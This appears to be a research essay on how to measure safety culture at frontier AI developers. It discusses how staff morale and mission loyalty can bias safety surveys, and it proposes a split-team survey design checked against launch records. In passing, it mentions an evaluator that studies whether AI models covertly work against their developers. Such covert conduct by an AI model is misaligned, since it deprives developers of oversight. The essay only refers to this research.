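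Each company answered as an organisation, so the questionnaire doesn't measure what staff perceive. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute asked each company whether it had a whistleblowing policy that covers staff working on frontier AI (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). A company can truthfully answer yes even if its staff are afraid to use the policy. According to the 2026 index, Meta's policy is reasonable on paper, but Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

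Because staff morale can't directly affect the experts' grades, the index could in principle serve as the second method that Campbell and Fiske recommended. However, the experts' grades may have their own halo effect. Across the nine companies, the published grades for governance correlate at 0.95 with grades for information sharing and at 0.77 with grades for current harms. Careful companies may be good at all three, or the experts may have let their overall opinion of each company influence every grade. Governance and information sharing also overlap as categories, because one of the four governance indicators is about how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy.

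Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views might make all the grades harsher, but they wouldn't obviously change how the companies rank.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria, some of them about "risk culture". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. xAI earned some credit on risk culture for surveying its employees, but those surveys cover developments in AI, not safety at xAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to on paper. A framework can also describe an excellent risk culture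 even if the company's employees have never read it.

### Surveys of people who work in AI

In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI labs, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. The answers are beliefs about how things should be, a kind of belief that Beus and colleagues kept out of their safety climate questionnaire.

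The closest thing to a safety climate survey of frontier developers is an anonymous survey written by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, and Coventry University. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist, but not morale. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

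Even with results, the survey would be hard to use for comparing companies. AIWI doesn't intend to rank them, and respondents can decline to name their employer. Staff with concerns are probably more likely than others to answer a survey from an organisation that protects people who raise them. Anonymity also makes it hard to confirm where respondents work, so AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

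*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting, the process by which employees gradually earn their shares.

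The question behind the 82% covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so the figure doesn't measure silence about safety specifically. Somebody who noticed an exaggerated claim in a sales presentation and said nothing would count. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a frontier developer. The figures on blacklisting and equity are still a useful sign of what people in the industry fear.

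### Letters and resignations at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The letter accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Altman returned as chief executive within a week of his dismissal.

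The letter is strong evidence of loyalty, but it doesn't show much about what staff thought of OpenAI's safety. An employee might have signed because she trusted Altman to be careful, because she feared the company would collapse, or because everyone around her was signing. A planned sale of staff shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was also at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove Altman and then signed the letter.

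Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team on how to control future AI systems, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which idealistic employees speak out and the company dissolves their team in a reorganisation.

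In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

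Doubts at OpenAI may have been more common than a comparison of 700 signatures with 13 would imply. An employee who refused to sign in November risked annoying nearly all her colleagues, while one who signed in June risked her career. The two letters also concerned different things, and an employee could agree with both.

Several people have left more recently over safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the OpenAI safety team's work on transparency, resigned in October (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was "broken".

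But KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had recently delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Robinson objected to OpenAI's general method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear, which he thought guaranteed periodic failures. He could have agreed with the survey statement "When a safety test goes badly, we delay the launch until we understand why" and still thought the culture was broken.

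People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of employees, and may be better informed or more worried than their colleagues. Low morale could also affect what they say, because someone who has fallen out with a manager may judge the company's safety more harshly. A halo effect can therefore make a safety score too low as well as too high.

### What staff say in private

Some employees will tell an outsider in confidence about safety concerns they wouldn't raise in public. In early 2024, the company Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one employee's worry that their lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it didn't want to slow down. Many of those with concerns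 thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

One of Gladstone's authors told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. If so, a company-wide average could hide a useful warning. For example, if 50 people who see the test results for new models give safety a 2 out of 5 and 950 others give it a 4, the average is 3.9.

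The most recent account of staff opinion is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. This is not enough to estimate what share of staff agree. The sources were describing their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, and if the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 people would be a quarter of 1%.

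An employee can also believe that a model is too dangerous to release without having a low opinion of the company's safety climate, because managers can give dangerous work a high safety priority. For example, an engineer might find a model terrifying and think her company is right not to release it. Other comments in Mills's report are closer to judgments of safety climate. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought executives did not grasp how severe the risks are.

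In reply, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

These doubts came in November 2026, when Anthropic had just gone public and an unreleased version of its model Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If staff inferred safety from success, as Staw's experiments suggest they might, they should have felt unusually safe then. But success at an AI developer differs from success at a grocery store, because it often consists of building a more capable model, which may also be harder to control. Good news could therefore raise morale scores while lowering safety scores, because it could make the best-informed staff more worried about safety.

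### When the mission is about safety

According to Platformer, OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab devoted to safely building artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match people at most tasks. When a company's mission includes safety, belief in the mission overlaps with belief that the company is safe.

The overlap is greatest in one part of mission enthusiasm, the belief that this company is the right one to pursue the mission. A firefighter can believe her department is the right one to put out the town's fires even if she thinks its chief is careless with the crew. An AI researcher who thinks her company is careless will find it harder to believe it is the right one to build AI safely, unless she thinks its rivals are worse.

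A mission score can correlate with an accurate safety score even with no halo effect and no fear of speaking out. Suppose the mission score is the average of two uncorrelated beliefs that vary equally. The first, that the purpose matters, is unrelated to how safe staff think the company is. The second, that this is the right company to pursue that purpose, correlates at 0.6 with how safe they think it is. The mission score will then correlate with the safety score at 0.42 (0.6 ÷ √2). As with good management, removing the overlap would make the safety score less accurate.

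A safety mission may also attract people with stricter standards. Robinson thinks AI safety measures should be as stringent as those in nuclear power plants. A colleague who used to work for a maker of photo-sharing apps might find the company's testing very thorough by comparison. On the same survey, he could give the same practices a 2 and she could give them a 5. A company that hires many people like Robinson could therefore get a lower safety score than a less careful rival.

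### Shares in the company

Employees who own shares have a financial reason not to damage the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for stronger whistleblower laws, but the case still shows how much money an employee could have at stake.

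Employees are less likely to inflate their answers to an anonymous survey as a deliberate way to protect the value of their shares. In a survey of 1,000 people, an employee who changes her answer from 2 to 4 raises the average by only 0.002, which will hardly affect the share price. Fear of being identified could distort her answer more, especially if the company reports results for teams of five. She may also find it uncomfortable to believe that her savings depend on something dangerous, and so come to think of it as safe. Her answer would then be sincere, and anonymity wouldn't change it.

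Recent dismissals could add to the fear of being identified. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, criticises OpenAI for firing three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken company procedures for handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to criticise the company, even in a survey described as anonymous.

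Shares can also keep unhappy people in their jobs. An employee who would otherwise resign may wait a year for her next shares to vest, and the survey would include her low scores for both morale and safety until then.

### New staff and missing doubters

After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Fast hiring or frequent departures could explain this, and either can change a safety score without any change in safety.

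New staff have seen few launches, so they have to rely more on their general impression of the company. If that impression is good, the score rises as the company grows. Suppose 1,000 existing employees rate safety 3.4 on average, and 1,000 recent recruits rate it 4.2. The overall average is 3.8, so a manager could report an improvement of 0.4 since last year even though nobody has changed their mind.

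Departures affect the correlation between safety and morale as well as the average. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.60 across all staff and both follow a bell curve. Then a fifth of the staff leave, and the company surveys those who remain:

| Who leaves | Correlation among those who stay | Rise in average safety score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0 |
| Those who rate safety lowest | 0.50 | 0.35 |
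| Those with the lowest safety and morale scores combined | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Those whose safety scores are furthest below their morale | 0.75 | 0.16 |

In the second and third rows, the correlation falls because the remaining staff differ less from one another. An analyst who found a correlation of 0.40 might wrongly conclude that this company's staff distinguish safety from morale better than hospital staff do, because the people whose answers would have shown otherwise had left.

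The last row describes people who love their work but leave on principle. Without them, fewer of the staff are both happy and worried about safety, so safety and morale scores become more closely correlated. In all three cases the departures raise the average safety score without making the company safer. They may make it less safe if those who left were the most likely to object to a bad test result.

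Doubters may also move to a competitor they consider safer and be happier there. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic less than a month after he left OpenAI. Such moves would widen the differences between companies on both safety and morale scores, so the correlation between company averages could rise even as the correlation within each company fell.

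## How could a survey at an AI lab separate safety from morale?

A survey could ask staff about decisions they have seen, collect safety and morale ratings from different people, and check both against company records. Researchers have tried most of these methods separately, in factories, universities and opinion polls. Nobody appears to have tested them together at an AI developer.

Staff would fill in two short forms, a month apart:

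| Form | Contents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nine general statements, five questions about events, three fictional companies to rate and one rating of the respondent's own company, three marker statements | 21 |
| Morale | Four statements on engagement, four on job satisfaction, four on the mission, three marker statements | 15 |

### Questions about trade-offs

In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria argue that employees learn how much safety matters by watching what happens when it conflicts with speed. If a supervisor praises safety but tells workers to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind, the workers will conclude that speed matters more. The questionnaire therefore includes items about these conflicts, such as whether top management "is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule".

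Zohar and Luria gave a survey with statements about trade-offs to 3,952 workers in 401 groups at 36 factories. Observers then watched each group at seven random times, and an inspector audited each factory. Groups with higher safety scores behaved more safely (a correlation of 0.38), and factories with higher scores did better in the audits (0.46). Neither the observations nor the audits relied on the workers' opinions. But the researchers report no measure of morale, so we can't tell whether statements about trade-offs separate safety from morale better than other statements do.

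The questionnaire covered what managers enforce, what they teach and what they merely say. Workers' scores for the three correlated at more than 0.80, which gives some reason to doubt that workers judged them separately. Managers who talk about safety may also enforce it, or workers may have formed one opinion of their managers and applied it to every question.

Asking about particular events leaves less room for a general opinion. For an AI developer, the questions might be:

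- How many model launches have you seen up close in the past six months?
- Before how many of them was a safety test unfinished, or its result worrying, a week before the planned date?
- How many of those launches did managers postpone?
- How many times did you see somebody raise a safety concern that would be costly to fix?
- How many times did managers then change the plan?

The second and fourth questions are needed because a count of delays means little without knowing how often there was reason to delay. A lab that postponed three of the ten launches that had unfinished tests was less careful than a lab that had one such launch and postponed it. Zohar and Luria cite their earlier research on army units, in which the share of conflicts that leaders resolved in favour of safety predicted the safety climate score.

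Asking for a number also prevents people from getting a top score by agreeing with everything. Workers could do that on Zohar and Luria's agreement scale, which left out negatively worded statements because workers were reluctant to answer them.

A halo effect could still bias answers to the event questions. In the experiments that Moody pooled, false good news shifted reports of specific behaviour about half as much as it shifted general evaluations. An employee who admires her managers may forget that they rushed a launch. However, several people will usually have seen the same launch, so an analyst can check whether their accounts match one another and the company's records.

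Each question should also cover only one thing. Beus and colleagues rejected a survey item saying that management both knows about safety problems and corrects them quickly, because someone who agrees with only half of it has no good answer.

The general statements should cover senior leaders and direct managers separately, since senior leaders probably make the launch decisions. In the factories, when a group's safety score differed greatly from its company's, the group's score was higher 84% of the time. Zohar and Luria took this to mean that supervisors were more committed to safety than top management. It could also mean that people prefer a boss they know to bosses they don't.

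### General or AI-specific wording

Employees at an AI developer could take "safety" to mean several things, including office fire drills, offensive chatbot answers and the risk of losing control of a model. Survey statements that name the hazards might therefore work better than general ones.

Keiser and Payne (2017), in *Safety Climate Measurement*, tested this with 746 people who worked in university research labs. Everyone rated nine general statements from an early version of the cross-industry questionnaire by Beus and colleagues, and the same nine with examples for their type of lab. For the statement "Equipment in my lab is checked to make sure it is free of faults", the examples for computer labs included wiring, stepladders and microwaves. The researchers varied which version came first, which made no detectable difference.

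In most labs the examples didn't help. Across five types of lab and six outcomes, only three of the 30 comparisons showed a significant difference, and one of those favoured the general statements. The other two came from a category that combined computer labs with labs that study human subjects. Among the 61 people in computer labs, the examples made a considerable difference:

| What the safety score was compared with | General statements | With examples |
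|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Following safety rules | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Injuries | −0.30 | −0.53 |

Keiser and Payne suggest that examples help most where people think less about safety. Programmers may need to be told what counts as a hazard, which chemists already know.

This is a modest argument for AI-specific wording. The computer sample was small, people reported their own injuries on the same form as their safety ratings, and the hazards were things like trailing cables. Keiser and Payne also didn't measure morale. In a study by He and colleagues, industry-specific questionnaires were, if anything, more closely related to working relationships than general ones were. Examples could clarify what "safety" means, but there is little reason to expect them to remove a halo effect.

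Keeping the general statements as well would allow comparisons with other industries, though these need care. Keiser and Payne found that people in different types of lab tended to answer some statements differently even when they had the same overall view of safety. This also happened with the versions that included examples.

### Fictional companies that everyone rates

Differences in standards are a particular concern if an AI developer attracts people who are strict about safety. Anchoring vignettes show how strict each person is by having everyone rate the same short descriptions on the scale they use to rate their own situation.

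Gary King and colleagues used them in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico had in their government. Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than Mexican respondents did, but they also gave higher ratings to fictional people who had very little say. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

An AI developer's survey could describe three companies that each reach launch day with a test for dangerous capabilities half finished. One launches and cancels the rest of the test, another launches and finishes the test a week later, and the last waits for the full results. Two employees might rate them, and their own company, like this:

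| How much priority does this company give to safety? (1 to 5) | Strict employee | Lenient employee |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and cancels the test | 1 | 2 |
| Launches and finishes the test later | 2 | 4 |
| Waits for the results | 4 | 5 |
| Own company | 2 | 4 |

The two employees' raw ratings of their own company are two points apart. But each rated it the same as the company that launches first and finishes the test later, so they agree about how careful it is.

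The adjustment assumes that people judge the fictional companies and their own by the same standard. But an employee who is devoted to her company may excuse things there that she would condemn elsewhere. Vignettes can correct for people who rate every company generously, but not for a halo effect limited to their own employer.

### Measuring morale, mission and survey habits

The morale scale needs enough statements to be reliable, or the safety score will look more distinct from morale than it is. If a single statement has a reliability of 0.4, eight similar ones have a combined reliability of about 0.84, so the proposed form has four on engagement and four on satisfaction. The analyst should also report engagement and satisfaction separately, because among firefighters satisfaction was more closely related to safety than engagement was.

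The survey could measure belief in the mission with two statements about whether the mission matters and two about whether this company is the right one to pursue it. Each pair needs its own score, because only belief in the company should depend much on how careful staff think it is.

A marker scale measures something that should be unrelated to everything else in the survey, in the same format. Some researchers use statements about liking the colour blue. If people who like blue also rate safety highly, the likely reason is a habit of agreeing with statements. A common adjustment is:

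adjusted correlation = (*r* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between safety and morale, and *m* is the marker's correlation with them. If *r* is 0.53 and *m* is 0.05, the adjusted correlation is 0.51, so the habit explains very little of the correlation.

Employees' opinions of the company should not affect how much they like blue, so this marker can't detect a halo effect. Statements about the canteen might detect one, but the canteen is a poorer marker because a well-run company may also have good food.

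### Splitting each team

In the first month, a random half of each team fills in the safety form and the other half fills in the morale form. The analyst compares one half's average safety score with the other half's average morale score. A month later the halves swap forms.

Suppose Ana loves her job and rates safety a 5, which is higher than it deserves. If she also fills in the morale form, her high opinion of the company raises both scores and makes them correlate. If her teammate Ben fills in the morale form instead, her private opinion can't affect his answers. Over many teams, private opinions like hers average out and don't add to the correlation.

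But if Ana and Ben love their manager, or their team just had a round of promotions, their shared good mood raises both her safety rating and his morale rating.

| Possible reason for the correlation | Same people answer both forms | Different teammates answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion of the company | Remains | Removed |
| One person's habit of agreeing | Remains | Removed |
| A mood or opinion that the team shares | Remains | Remains |
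| Good management that improves both | Remains | Remains |

Comparing teams can't reveal whether a mood shared by the whole company has inflated safety scores. If a record quarter cheers up every team equally, it raises the average safety score but doesn't make teams with higher morale score higher on safety. Records of launch decisions might reveal the inflation.

Splitting a team also makes its averages noisier. In Zohar and Luria's factories, the average safety score of a group of about ten people had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.67 for half a group. (The article also reports that only 17% of the variation was between groups, which doesn't fit the 0.80 and would imply about 0.50 for half a group.) If both scores had a reliability of 0.67, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as only 0.40, so the analyst has to correct for the noise.

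The month between forms reduces the effect of a bad day. No big launch or round of redundancies should fall in that month, because either could change what staff think. Some people will drop out, as more than a third of the firefighters in Sawhney's study did in a month, and those with low morale may be the most likely to leave the survey.

### Outside administration

Staff may answer more freely if the company never sees their forms. Zohar and Luria's team collected anonymous questionnaires by hand during working hours and kept managers from finding out who had taken part. The response rate was 88%, compared with about 45% in NASA's survey. Paid time and a room to fill in the forms probably also helped.

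Some outside evaluators now work inside AI developers, and they could give out the forms, keep the team codes away from managers, and compare the answers with launch records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to staff and assess how a company operates.

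The main obstacle may be publication. In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

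If the same terms applied to a staff survey, OpenAI could block most of the results, because nobody can independently confirm that an employee feels comfortable raising concerns. Answers about events would be harder to block, since an assessor could confirm a postponed launch from the company's records.

Anthropic has also restricted what evaluators publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. Average safety and morale scores shouldn't help competitors build models, so an agreement could guarantee that the evaluator will publish them whatever they turn out to be.

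The pilots also vary in length. Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI, long enough to give two forms a month apart. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay by staff whom OpenAI must approve. All these evaluators specialise in AI models, so they would presumably need help from a survey specialist.

### How many people and teams?

If safety and morale scores correlate at 0.80, the uncertainty depends heavily on the sample:

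| Number of people, teams or companies compared | 95% confidence interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

If the analyst compares the averages of 60 teams, the table's interval for a sample of 60 applies, no matter how many people answered, and correcting for noise widens it. An analysis of individuals is also somewhat less precise than the table implies, because teammates tend to give similar answers.

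Only a handful of developers can be compared, so the top row applies, and its interval is too wide to be useful. Each developer therefore has to answer the question by comparing its own teams.

### Deciding in advance what would count

An analyst who sees the results first can usually find a test that supports the preferred conclusion. The company and the outside organisation should therefore publish their rules before anyone fills in a form. One reasonable set of rules uses the correlation between half-teams, corrected for noise, and borrows Rönkkö and Cho's cutoffs:

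| 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Upper end below 0.8 | Distinct |
| Upper end from 0.8 to just under 0.9 | Partly distinct |
| Upper end 0.9 or more, lower end 0.8 or more | Indistinguishable |
| Upper end 0.9 or more, lower end below 0.8 | Inconclusive |

A safety score could pass this test and still have nothing to do with safety. If half the staff misread the questions as being about office security, the score might still be distinct from morale. So the rules should include a check against records, such as how often each team waited when a safety test conflicted with a deadline. If safety scores don't help predict this once morale is taken into account, the conclusion should drop one level, from "distinct" to "partly distinct" or from "partly distinct" to "indistinguishable".

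The cutoffs are a matter of judgement. A regulator who wants to reward companies for high scores might reasonably demand a lower correlation than a manager who only wants to know which teams to visit.

### An invented company

Suppose a developer surveys 120 teams of ten people who build or test models, and team averages are as reliable as in Zohar and Luria's factories, at 0.80 for ten people and 0.67 for five. The mission scales are shorter, so their reliability for five people is only 0.50.

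| Safety score compared with | Who answered | Correlation | Corrected for noise | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morale | Same ten people, a month apart | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| Morale | Different halves of the team | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| "This is the right company" | Different halves of the team | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| "The purpose matters" | Different halves of the team | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |

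The corrected correlation between safety and morale falls from 0.73 to 0.60 when different people supply the two scores. This suggests that people's private opinions and habits account for some of the overlap, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. The remaining correlation could reflect good management, a real effect of safety on morale, or moods that teams share.

The upper end of the interval for morale is 0.81, so the safety score is provisionally "partly distinct". The interval should be a little wider, because it treats the reliabilities as exactly known. With 200 teams and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.77 and the score would be "distinct".

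In the records of the 120 teams, the share of conflicts in which a team waited for its tests correlates at 0.35 with the safety scores and 0.20 with the morale scores, using half-team averages. After the analyst corrects for noise in the scores, morale alone explains 6% of the variation in waiting, and morale and safety together explain 18%. That 12-point increase is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size, so the analyst keeps the verdict "partly distinct".

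If the correlation between the safety scores and waiting had been only 0.15, the scores would have added less than one percentage point, and the verdict would have dropped to "indistinguishable".

Safety is also partly distinct from the belief that this is the right company, and apparently almost unrelated to the belief that the company's purpose matters. Averaging the two beliefs into one mission score would have hidden this difference.

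### What the survey would cost

Staff would answer 36 questions over two sittings, and several questions would require them to remember events or read a vignette. Some would tire and start answering carelessly. The company could save time by dropping the vignettes if it only wanted to study its own teams, but it would then know less about whether some teams judge more strictly than others.

Anonymity is a bigger problem. The survey can omit names, because the analyst can compute every average from team codes. But in a team of five, a manager may easily guess who gave the only low score, and splitting the team between forms leaves only two or three people on each. If only one member attended a launch, her answers to the event questions identify her. An outside organisation could keep the codes and refuse to report on any team with fewer than ten respondents. Merging small teams would protect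 more people, but the combined average could hide a careless team if the others are careful.

A company might also refuse to allow team codes. Administrators at Keiser and Payne's university barred the researchers from collecting identifying data, so they couldn't average the answers within each lab or compare them with official injury records. At an AI developer, the same decision would rule out both the split-team comparison and the check against launch records.

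Many employees also won't be able to answer the event questions. They need an option such as "I wasn't in a position to see this", because making them guess would bring back the halo effect. If only three people in a team of ten have seen a launch, the reliability of the team's average could fall from 0.80 to about 0.55. The drop may be smaller if people who describe the same launch agree more closely than people who rate a general climate. The analyst could calculate event scores only for teams that work on launches and report how many people elsewhere chose the "wasn't in a position" option, so the company would learn if hardly anyone can see how launch decisions are made.
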